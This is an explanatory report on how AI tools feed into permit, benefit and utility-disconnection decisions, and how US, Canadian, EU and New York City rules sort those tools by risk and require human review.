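# Human review and manual fallback for AI-informed decisions on permits, benefits and utility shutoffs

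## How AI enters decisions on permits, benefits and utility service

Public agencies and utilities make a great many routine decisions about people and businesses. They decide whether a house extension meets the building code, whether a new claimant can have money this week, and whether a household behind on its bills keeps its power. Some of them now use artificial intelligence to read the documents, score the case or suggest a result. An AI-informed decision is any decision about a person or business in which an AI output plays a part, whether a human or the system takes the final step. It is an adverse decision if it denies, reduces, suspends or ends a permit, benefit or service, or imposes a penalty.

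The US federal government keeps an inventory of its AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses in 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. A use's risk tier determines which safeguards apply. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing. Brookings puts the overall increase from 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts it at 105%, evidently because they use different totals for 2024.

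The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies a decision as fully automated when a system makes it alone, and as partially automated when a system gives the officer a score, summary, recommendation or intermediate finding. The directive applies in both cases, even if an officer signs the final decision. It covers sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, but not sorting them by age or province under a rule spelled out in legislation. It also excludes clerical checks that every mandatory field has an entry.

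In a typical case, software can read the documents, order the queue, flag suspected fraud, score risk, recommend a result, draft the notice and carry out the decision.

### A permit application

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes two stages of review for an application to build a townhouse. Intake screeners check that the application is complete, then plan reviewers from several departments check the design against the land-use and building codes. A typical application for this kind of small housing goes through 2.6 rounds at intake and 3.7 at plan review, and each round takes about a month. The median project took 54.5 calendar days to clear intake and another 161 to clear plan review.

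CivCheck, a commercial product, uses AI to read PDF plans and turn their content into structured data. It then runs fixed checks on the data, such as whether the geotechnical report is included or whether the side yard meets the minimum. Seattle tested it in 2025 outside its live permit system. City staff estimated that the 34 completeness checks the vendor set up would cut intake time from 54.5 days to 29, and that a tool covering every intake check would cut it to 8. Both estimates assume that applicants fix everything the tool flags, so they are closer to the largest possible reduction than to a forecast.

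Toronto has opened the same tool to the public. The city's August 2026 page, *Building Permit Application Pre-Check*, describes a voluntary pilot for residential buildings with up to two dwelling units. Applicants upload their drawings before they apply, and the tool labels each item "likely compliant," "needs attention" or "not compliant." City staff still review every application in full and make all final decisions, whether or not the applicant used the tool.

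This is among the mildest uses of AI in permitting, but it can still affect the review. The applicant has to attach the pre-check report to the application. The city asks for it only to confirm that the applicant finished the pre-check, but the report also puts the machine's findings in the reviewer's file. That makes automation bias possible, which is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. City of Seattle reviewers raised a related worry about checklists, that colleagues might look only at the listed items.

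Vendors also sell tools for later stages of the process. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026) describes one as completing a first-pass review of site and building plans in under two minutes, giving a citation for every finding and leaving final authority to staff. Guides like this rely partly on vendors' claims.

Using AI to order the queue can affect who gets a permit, even though it only sorts applications and seems the most harmless of these uses. If a city ranks applications by a machine-generated complexity score, those at the bottom wait longer. Where a single round of review already takes a month, a builder with an outstanding loan may give up before any official has made a decision.

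### A benefit payment

New claimants of Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot pay their bills before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates, before payment, the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines them.

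The employee does not see the score or know that a model picked the case, and the department also mixes in control cases. This design seems sensible, because employees cannot defer to a score they have not seen. An employee who handles referrals all day may still assume that a referral means suspicion, and how much the control cases weaken that assumption depends on how many there are.

DWP states that there is "no automated decision making by the model", which is true in the narrow sense that the model never declines anyone. But in the same record, DWP compares flagged requests with requests "that are approved automatically", so some claimants are paid without an official looking at their case. Officials decide the flagged requests, and the model strongly influences which requests are flagged.

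The flag itself also delays payment, because the money waits until an employee has reviewed the request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports in its fairness assessment that the median delay was zero days for requests that no fraud control had stopped, and one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved. A day is short, though less so for someone who applied because they had no money, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. In a scheme with a longer backlog, the same flag would have the effect of a refusal until an official reached the case, even if the official then approved it.

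DWP told a parliamentary committee that its staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5.0 million. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives an estimate of £4.4 million since May 2022. Both figures are small compared with the £0.8 billion of advances in one year. DWP argues that its controls as a whole prevented far more fraud indirectly.

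### An overdue utility account

When a customer misses a payment, the billing system marks the account overdue and the utility sends a disconnection notice. The customer may then call and agree to a repayment plan. If nothing works, the utility cuts the supply, but most accounts never reach that point. In the Vermont Public Utility Commission's *All Utility Data, 2025* (2026), utilities report 527,240 disconnection notices and 10,411 disconnections, about one for every fifty notices. They sent nearly the same number of notices in January (47,401) and April (46,676), but made 79 disconnections in January and 2,229 in April. A notice on its own therefore predicts very little. The outcome depends on what happens between the notice and the cut-off, which is when any AI that ranks accounts or handles calls would be used.

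Documented uses of AI in utilities' dealings with customers mostly involve handling enquiries. The American Public Power Association's *AI and Utilities* (2026), a magazine issue from the trade body for US community-owned utilities, lists about fifty uses among the association's members, and none of them is deciding whether to disconnect a customer. Colorado Springs Utilities gives its call-centre staff AI-written call summaries, which have cut the work after each call by 20 seconds. Greenville Electric Utility System in Texas runs a customer chatbot that gives prepared answers or directs people to a page on the utility's website. In one week it took 117 queries from 77 people and, by the utility's count, resolved 78% of them.

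Even these modest uses could lead to a shutoff without any system making the decision to disconnect. Suppose a customer phones to say that someone in the house depends on an oxygen machine, and the summary of the call leaves this out. The next agent to open the account sees the overdue balance but not the medical need that should have stopped the disconnection.

Automation in the last steps of the process is usually older and simpler than AI. *Arlington Water Utilities Puts Technology to Work to Better Serve Customers* (Peterson, 2020) describes an automatic email to water customers within 24 hours of disconnection. In New Zealand, prepay customers, who make up 1.4% of consumers, lose power automatically when their credit runs out, according to the Electricity Authority's *Disconnection statistics* (2026). The regulator adds that some customers choose prepay for the control it gives them.

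Remote switching removes the technician's visit and a chance to notice that a household is in trouble, according to *Remote de-energisation and re-energisation* by EWON, the energy and water ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales. The Free Press Journal's *Uttar Pradesh Government Announces Major Smart Meter Relief* reports that ministers in the Indian state ordered a five-stage text-message warning and a ban on cut-offs on Sundays and holidays. In May 2026 the state took its smart meters out of prepaid mode after consumers complained, according to Business Today's *UP smart meter rules changed* (2026).

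### Rules, predictions and language models

These systems differ in kind, and so do their mistakes.

Fixed-rule automation applies a condition that a person wrote in advance, such as cutting off service when a customer's credit reaches zero. It is predictable, and its typical error is to apply a rule correctly to a case the rule does not fit. In the City of Seattle test, CivCheck flagged four applications as needing a topographic survey that the human screener had waived. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff consulted the geotechnical team and dropped the requirement.

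A statistical prediction model learns from past cases which features went with a known outcome. It then estimates the probability of that outcome in a new case and flags the case if the probability passes a cut-off that someone has chosen. The DWP model is of this type, trained on the outcomes of earlier advance requests. Such a model can be useful on average, but its typical error is to flag an innocent person who resembles earlier fraudsters. It can also repeat mistakes in the past decisions it learned from.

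A language model generates text, such as a summary of a file or a draft letter. The text can read fluently and still make claims that the file doesn't support, or leave out an important detail. The American Public Power Association reports that the procurement team at Colorado Springs Utilities has begun using AI to compare suppliers' bids. According to the report, the manager in charge warns that staff must still check the summary against the proposal.

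Many products combine these types. CivCheck uses AI to read drawings, then checks them against fixed rules. City of Seattle reviewers complained that it failed to recognise text in images. If the software misreads a drawing, even a correct rule can give the wrong answer.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a flag on a case that has nothing wrong with it. A false negative is a real problem that gets no flag. Seattle's intake test, on 29 applications that staff had already screened, gives real counts:

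| | Staff found a fault | Staff found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| CivCheck flagged it | 48 | 4 (false positives) |
| CivCheck did not flag it | 7 (false negatives) | not counted |

CivCheck caught 48 of the 55 faults it was set up to check for, or 87%, and 48 of its 52 flags were correct. Staff had also logged 35 faults of kinds it wasn't set up to check, so it caught 53% of all 90. Applicants who take a clean result to mean that their application is complete need to know the 53% figure, but vendors are more likely to quote the 87%.

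In the plan-review part of the test, City of Seattle staff use "false positive" for a check that CivCheck passed and a reviewer then corrected, which is the reverse of its meaning in fraud work. They counted 6.4% of results as missed corrections and 1.9% as needless flags. That comes to about 105 disagreements over the 1,262 checks in the test, yet reviewers left feedback on only 86 checks. Reviewers therefore seem to have overridden the tool at least 19 times without leaving feedback, which is a reason to be wary of any accuracy figure that counts a lack of feedback as agreement.

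In fraud detection, a false positive makes an honest claimant wait, while a false negative costs taxpayers money. Lowering the cut-off for flagging requests produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. DWP also sends reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests, because otherwise nobody would find the false negatives. It reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as well as random selection. But at a hypothetical fraud rate of 2 in 100 requests, about 6 in 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent, and the other 94 would come from honest people.

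The errors also fall unevenly across groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and flags were correct about equally often for both groups. DWP treats this equal accuracy as partly reassuring, but if flags are equally accurate and one group gets 2.27 times as many, people in that group also face a wrongful stop at least 2.27 times as often per request. The IMA (2026), a UK watchdog for citizens' rights, received assurances that nationality is not a factor in the model. The model could still flag non-UK nationals more often, because other features of a claim may correlate with nationality.

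The department found minimal concern of unfair treatment and decided to retrain the model. However, all its figures count a flag as correct when an employee refuses the payment, even if the employee wrongly refused an honest claimant.

### Four meanings of "human in the loop"

Agencies use this phrase for at least four arrangements, which protect people to very different degrees.

In some systems, an official reviews the individual case and makes the decision before anything takes effect. Toronto's plan reviewers do this for every application, and employees at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) do it for flagged requests. Whether this review is meaningful depends on the official's authority, information, skill and time.

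Monitoring means that staff watch the system across many cases. The American Public Power Association reports that Greenville's team read the chatbot's responses daily for the first few weeks and now reads them every quarter. DWP's fairness assessment is also a form of monitoring. It can lead to a better model, but it does not result in payment to people whose requests employees have already wrongly declined.

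Review on request starts only when the affected person asks an official to look again, such as when a customer disputes a balance before the shutoff date. An appeal is a formal challenge to a decision already made, heard by someone with the power to overturn it. Both depend on people knowing that something went wrong and having the time and energy to pursue it.

DWP handles appeals about advances through its ordinary route and has no separate process for the model. It tells claimants in its privacy policy, in general terms, that it may use AI. The employee who declines a request does not know whether the model flagged it. This blinding keeps the review independent, but it also means the employee cannot tell the claimant about the flag, which makes the flag very hard to contest.

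## How agencies sort AI uses by risk

A chatbot that tells people an office's opening hours needs fewer safeguards than a model that helps decide whether to stop someone's benefits, so governments sort AI uses into risk tiers. The US federal government and the European Union list certain purposes and put AI used for them in the upper tier. Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire that assigns points to answers about the system, its data and its effects, and the total determines the tier.

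A list of high-risk purposes is quick to apply. If it includes benefits decisions, an agency will struggle to argue that its benefits model isn't covered. But a list works badly for purposes its drafters didn't think of. A questionnaire can assign a risk level to any use, but the result depends on how its designers weighted the questions and on the answers of a team that usually wants to go ahead.

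### The US list of presumed high-impact uses

The US rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB's director, Vought (2025), replaced a Biden-era memorandum and has a single upper tier, high-impact AI. To count as high-impact, an AI system must produce output that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect can be on health, housing or credit as well as on rights and government services.

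The memorandum does not define "principal basis", so an AI use's classification depends a lot on how the agency interprets the phrase. Because the test is "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, a fraud score can qualify even if the official also relied on bank statements. However, under a footnote, AI can be part of the process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, as long as the decision isn't really based on its output.

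An AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the definition of AI includes systems that only assist. An agency therefore can't call a benefits model low-risk just because a caseworker signs every refusal. It has to ask what the caseworker's decision is based on. If caseworkers almost always follow the model and seldom look further, its output is a principal basis for the refusals. An agency that has never counted overrides, the decisions in which a reviewer departs from the AI output, has little evidence of how much its caseworkers rely on the model.

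The memorandum does not cover purely rule-based software. Its definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" and those that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. A statistical model still counts as AI even if it is small and uses only a handful of variables. Officials can therefore end a benefit using a formula they wrote by hand without any of the memorandum's safeguards, even though they would need all of them if a model had learned nearly the same formula from past cases.

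To leave less to judgement, the memorandum lists 15 categories, lettered a to o, that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Item m, on benefits, covers people's ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits, decisions on those requests, recipients' continued eligibility, fraud detection, and penalties connected with benefits. Permits have no item of their own, although item m's reference to critical services and "processes" may be broad enough to cover some of them. A permit tool could also fall under a safety item, such as the one on the design of public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed.

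An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the chief AI officer, a post that every agency must fill. That officer can reverse the finding at any time and must give it to OMB only if OMB asks. The agency must also publish a summary of each finding and the reasons for it. The presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency can avoid it by arguing that the AI is not a principal basis, which is the same argument it would have used if there were no list.

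For uses that stay in the tier, agencies must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, a way to give feedback, and, when appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

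One of the two ways an agency can keep using AI without the full set of safeguards is to run it as a pilot. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must let people opt in and out when possible and must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and wrongly losing a benefit does a claimant as much harm during a pilot as after launch.

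The other way is a waiver, which exempts a particular system from one or more safeguards. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year.

The memorandum binds federal executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not states, cities or private utilities. It doesn't cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who discovers that an agency never tested its model would have to sue under some other law.

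### What US agencies did by the deadline

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 (12%) are high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives roughly 16% for the equivalent Biden-era categories in 2024. NASA accounts for part of the drop. It began to include research projects, which raised its count from 18 uses to 425, only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, and a narrower test for high-impact uses may explain some of the remaining gap.

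Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category for those they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. These make up one in five of the 555 uses in the two groups. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she considers extremely narrow.

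Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objects that AI usually feeds into a human process, which makes it very hard to tell whether it is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to avoid, but it would put a tool that summarises files in the same tier as a fraud score, so an agency would need a second step to tell them apart.

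The inventory does not reliably show whether the safeguards exist. Most high-impact uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Friedler notes that the department gave less detail about its risk management than in 2024. She says it may be taking the same care but publishing less about it. The Department of Health and Human Services has more AI uses than any other agency but classes very few as high-impact, which is surprising given its public health role. Some agencies also don't keep the identification numbers that would let outsiders track a use from year to year.

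In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs have the best claim to have met the deadline. Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't comply, and its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, where the deadline did not apply. These are the agencies' own accounts, and a completed form field is weaker evidence of compliance than a test result.

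Other agencies had met only part of the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot. Its other two high-impact uses had some of the safeguards, but neither inventory entry described an appeal process. For a benefit or permit decision, that would be one of the most serious omissions, because a wrong refusal is often discovered only through an appeal.

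Some uses left the high-impact tier because an agency relabelled them. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards. The Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department's change may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, the new labels appeared around the deadline, and the relabelled uses no longer had to meet it.

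The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. They may still have met the deadline, which required agencies to document their safeguards and be ready to report them to OMB. Publishing the inventory is a separate duty. But Justice and Homeland Security have the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs, so outsiders could not check a large share of these uses. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was unsympathetic to delays in general and noted that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

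Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes one from the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The review was not required, because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact. Relabelling a use as not high-impact is easier than getting a waiver, which must be recertified every year, so the small number of waivers is weak evidence of how many systems lack safeguards.

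### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada starts with a test close to Friedler's, since its directive also applies to partly automated decisions. It covers even software that only follows fixed rules, if that software assists or replaces human judgement in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It also covers live pilots once their outputs help decide real cases. According to the Government of Canada, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and to systems that they developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, provinces, cities or their utilities.

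A department then fills in the questionnaire that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The largest groups are on data (55 points) and on the effects on people and the environment (52). The department's total as a percentage of 169 gives one of four impact levels:

| Impact level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may take the final decision |
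|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system or a human |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The system or a human |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting, hard to reverse | A human only |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A human only |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking the data and providing recourse. If the department gets at least 80% of these points (62), it takes 15% off its risk score. This deduction moves a system with 87 to 99 risk points from level III to level II, which removes the duty to have a human make the final decision. That might be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department answers the questions itself.

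The scoring also gives little weight to the type of decision, which is worth only 8 points, less than 5% of the total. A system that scored the maximum of 60 points for the type of decision and its effects combined, but nothing elsewhere, would reach only level II. Such a system would nearly always score on data and design too, but using little data still lowers a harmful system's score. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk can lower the tier. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch, which should fill some of these gaps.

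The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already requires a human to intervene at specific points in level III and IV decisions and to make the final decision. A department also needs approval from its deputy head to run a level III system, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to run a level IV system.

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would still require a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. They would replace the intervention points with "clearly defined human involvement" and require humans to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and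 be able to override it. At levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but humans would have to take part in quality assurance and be able to override its decisions.

The rule very likely survived into the final version, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still linked the extent of human involvement to the impact level in May 2026. But the draft is weaker authority than the text in force, and the two differ at least in their section numbers.

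### The EU list and New York City's reporting law

The EU AI Act is a law that binds companies, including private utilities, as well as government departments. It bans a few practices and applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. Some of these systems are safety parts of products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, policing and access to essential services. The essential services area includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

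As in the US, a system with a listed purpose can be exempt. It is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that materially influences the outcome of a decision does not qualify for the exemption, and this test should cover more systems than the US "principal basis" test does. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or financial situation. The vendor normally makes the assessment, so a public agency may receive a product already declared not to be high-risk.

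None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* gives these dates from a draft. The text of the amending act from the Council of the European Union (2026) records the European Parliament's position of 16 June 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the act took effect on 27 July with the same dates. Until December 2027, an agency in the EU can therefore run a benefits model without the AI Act's high-risk safeguards, including the human oversight that Article 14 requires, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

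Cities can set their own criteria. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022, as enacted, requires city agencies to report each year on every algorithmic tool they use to make or help make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services. Tools that produce risk scores count, but spreadsheets and spellcheckers do not. The law therefore creates only two tiers, reportable and not reportable. Its criteria are broad, but it does not require agencies to test the tools they report or to keep a human decision-maker.

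### Three systems under the four schemes

Suppose that an agency bound by each scheme wanted to use a building-plan checker, a benefit-fraud score, and a model that ranks overdue water accounts for disconnection. The likely results are as follows, though an agency's lawyers could argue with several of them:

| | Building-plan checker | Benefit-fraud score | Ranking of overdue water accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
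| US memorandum | Not high-impact if staff review every plan independently | Presumed high-impact | No clear category |
| Canadian directive | Level I or II | Level II or III | Probably level II |
| EU AI Act | Not on the list | Probably high-risk | Between several entries |
| New York City law | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |

The plan checker is the least risky of the three. If it works like CivCheck, it applies fixed rules to what an AI has read from the drawings, so it still falls under the US memorandum, which covers any function that relies on AI. Its risk tier depends on how staff use the results. In Toronto they review every application in full, so the tool is hardly a principal basis for the decision. If a city cut its number of reviewers and let those who remain approve whatever the tool had passed, the same software would become a principal basis for decisions about building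 safety, and an agency under the US rules would have to move it up a tier.

Canada's directive would cover the checker once its report reached an officer's file. The checker would probably score low, because building plans contain little sensitive personal data and applicants can correct and resubmit a refused plan. Annex III has no entry for building permits, so the EU's high-risk duties would not apply. Neither the US memorandum nor the Canadian directive binds the two cities that have tried the tool, because Seattle is not a US federal agency and Toronto is not a Canadian federal institution.

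The fraud score is the easiest use to classify from a list, because item m of the US memorandum names fraud detection. An agency could still try to rebut the presumption by using DWP's design for benefit advances, in which the employee never sees the score. It could then argue that the score is not a principal basis for any refusal. That is a reasonable argument about refusals, but it fails for the delay, because the score itself holds up the payment and the memorandum covers actions as well as decisions. The agency would have to argue that the delay is too short to be significant, which is easier when the median delay is one day than when it is three weeks.

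In Canada, the risk level could depend on the deduction for safeguards. Suppose a department's fraud-scoring system gets 96 of the 169 risk points, or 57%, which puts it at level III. If it also earns at least 62 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 81.6, or 48%, which puts it at level II. This would affect a scheme like DWP's, which approves some requests automatically. At level III a human must take the final decision, and the rule as written makes no exception for decisions in the claimant's favour. At level II the department could keep approving requests automatically, and could refuse them automatically too.

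Under the EU Act, a vendor might argue that a fraud score only selects claims for closer review and does not judge eligibility, but this argument is weak if the review can end in a refusal. The exemption for preparatory tasks would not help the vendor either, because scoring claimants on their likelihood of fraud is profiling. DWP is outside all four schemes because it is a British department.

The water model is the hardest to place on the lists. Item a of the US memorandum covers the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, which don't include ranking unpaid bills. Item m covers benefits and critical federal services, but a household that pays for its water is a customer rather than a claimant. The general definition does cover access to critical government services and effects on health. The agency could argue that it still doesn't apply, because the debt is the principal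 basis for a shutoff and the model only decides the order.

But the order alone can determine which households lose service. Suppose 500 accounts are far enough behind for disconnection and the utility's crews can visit 50 a week. All 500 households owe money, so the model's ranking determines which 50 lose their water this week. If the other 450 use the extra time to pay or agree a repayment plan, many of them will never be disconnected. In this case the ranking should count as a principal basis for the decision, but an agency that preferred the lower tier could defend the opposite view.

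The EU Act has a similar gap. Its infrastructure entry covers safety components in the supply of water, and a billing model is not one. Its benefits entry covers public assistance such as social security and housing support, which does not obviously include metered water. The closest match may be the entry on creditworthiness and credit scores, which the Act's preamble justifies partly by the effect of such scores on access to essential services such as electricity. A model that predicts which customers won't pay looks a lot like a credit score, but a utility could argue that it is collecting an old debt and not deciding whether to give new credit.

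Canada's questionnaire avoids this gap because a use doesn't have to match a listed category. It asks how long the effects last and whether they are reversible, and a utility can restore water within hours of a payment. A team that thinks of the typical customer will therefore give low scores for effects and probably end up at level II, where no human has to make the final decision. The team might answer quite differently if it considered a household with a newborn or a dialysis patient.

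Most utilities that shut off water are local bodies or private companies, so neither the US memorandum nor the Canadian directive binds them. New York City's law would apply to the city's own water department. The EU Act would bind public and private suppliers from December 2027 if the model counts as high-risk. A utility could avoid the question of whether its model is high-risk by replacing it with a fixed rule that disconnects customers with the largest debts first. The same number of households would lose their water, but the rule would not count as AI under the US memorandum and probably not under the EU Act.

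## Benefit and permit decisions that must keep a human decision-maker

Canada's federal directive requires a human to make the final decision when a system scores high enough on a questionnaire. Lawmakers can also reserve particular decisions for a person, however low the system scores. An adverse reserved decision takes effect only after a human decision-maker, a named official with legal authority over the case, has made it. Software may still collect the documents, score the case and draft the letter.

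The alternative is to let the machine's result take effect and give the person a right to appeal. An agency can truthfully claim human oversight under both arrangements. But reserving the decision for an official means that someone has to look at the case before the benefit stops, whereas with only a right to appeal, a claimant has to act first when the machine is wrong, and live without the money in the meantime.

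An agency that relies on appeals to correct errors can reduce the harm by paying the benefit until the appeal is over, but this only helps people who appeal. Suppose a system ends 1,000 benefits, 50 of them wrongly, and one in five of the wronged claimants appeals. Ten people keep their money and the other 40 lose it. If an official had to make each decision, the official would see all 50 cases, although that only helps if they spot the errors.

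### The case for reserving a decision

The case for keeping a human decision-maker rests on four premises: a mistake does serious harm, assessing the facts takes judgement, the law gives the decision to an official, and an appeal comes too late to undo the damage. There are objections to all four premises, and some are good.

Serious harm is the easiest premise to accept, since losing money for food is worse than waiting for a fence permit, but it supports choosing the more accurate decision-maker, which is not always a human. If a model wrongly ended 2% of the benefits it reviewed and caseworkers wrongly ended 5%, reserving the decision for caseworkers would wrongly end benefits for three more households in every hundred. This objection probably holds where someone has measured the model against the true facts of each case. Agencies seldom have such a measurement, and DWP's fraud figures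 don't provide one.

Automation also increases the scale of mistakes. A system that misapplies a rule gets every case wrong from the day it starts, whereas a caseworker who misunderstands the rule gets only their own cases wrong. A low average error rate in testing gives little protection against such a mistake.

Some decisions need much more judgement than others. In an example from the Government of Canada, a regulation limits a programme to people aged 18 or over, so software that applies the limit replaces no judgement. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment requires judgement, because the official has to hear the reason and decide whether to believe it.

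Human judgement is also inconsistent. Two caseworkers can read the same file and reach different results, and it is hard to justify a claimant losing a benefit because of who was on duty. Software can apply the same rule to the same file every time, but two people with identical files may be in different situations. If one missed an appointment because she was in hospital and the other forgot, and neither file gives the reason, treating them the same means either penalising the first unfairly or being lenient with the second. Consistency is therefore a good reason to automate decisions that depend on a clear rule and an undisputed fact, but a much weaker one for other decisions.

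If a statute gives a decision to an official, a result that no official adopted may have no legal force. But a legislature can change that requirement, and an official can satisfy it by signing whatever the machine produces. Its practical value is that somebody has to answer for the result. A court or a supervisor can ask an official why they ended a benefit and order them to reconsider.

The AI Now Institute, a US research and advocacy group, argues in *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* that some algorithmic decisions are impossible to remedy afterwards. It wants people to have the right to opt out before the decision and a timely appeal to a human after it. The right to opt out beforehand seems right for decisions about rent money, because back pay six months later does not return a lost flat.

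But human review takes time, and the people kept waiting can also be poor. If caseworkers spend their days rechecking terminations, new applicants wait longer for their first payment. Permit offices have a similar problem. Lorinc reports in the magazine *Western City* that California has tightened its "shot clocks", the deadlines for housing approvals and permits. Michael Lane of SPUR, a San Francisco Bay Area planning research group, told him that staff can keep up only by using the new technology.

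The best reply to the objection that human review causes delay is to reserve only adverse decisions for officials. Suppose an agency renews 10,000 benefits a year, its software proposes to end 600 of them, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing the 600 would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one official's time. Reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years. Delay is therefore a strong objection to reserving every decision, but a fairly weak one to reserving only refusals and terminations.

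### *Goldberg v. Kelly*

The argument about late appeals has had constitutional force in the US since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. Welfare officials in the case accepted that this applied to ending a benefit, but disputed whether the recipient was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped or only afterwards.

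New York City's procedure was quite thorough on paper. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss it with that person first. If the caseworker still thought the person ineligible, a supervisor had to agree before the recipient was sent a letter giving the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could include a written statement. If that official also found the person ineligible, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then request a full hearing before an independent state officer, and would get back pay if they won. State rules allowed ten working days to hold the hearing and another twelve to decide, but officials did not keep to these limits.

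As many as three officials could therefore have considered a case before payments stopped, but the Court still held the procedure unconstitutional because recipients could not speak in person to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. An agency does not meet that requirement by adding a caseworker's sign-off, or even three sign-offs, to an AI recommendation.

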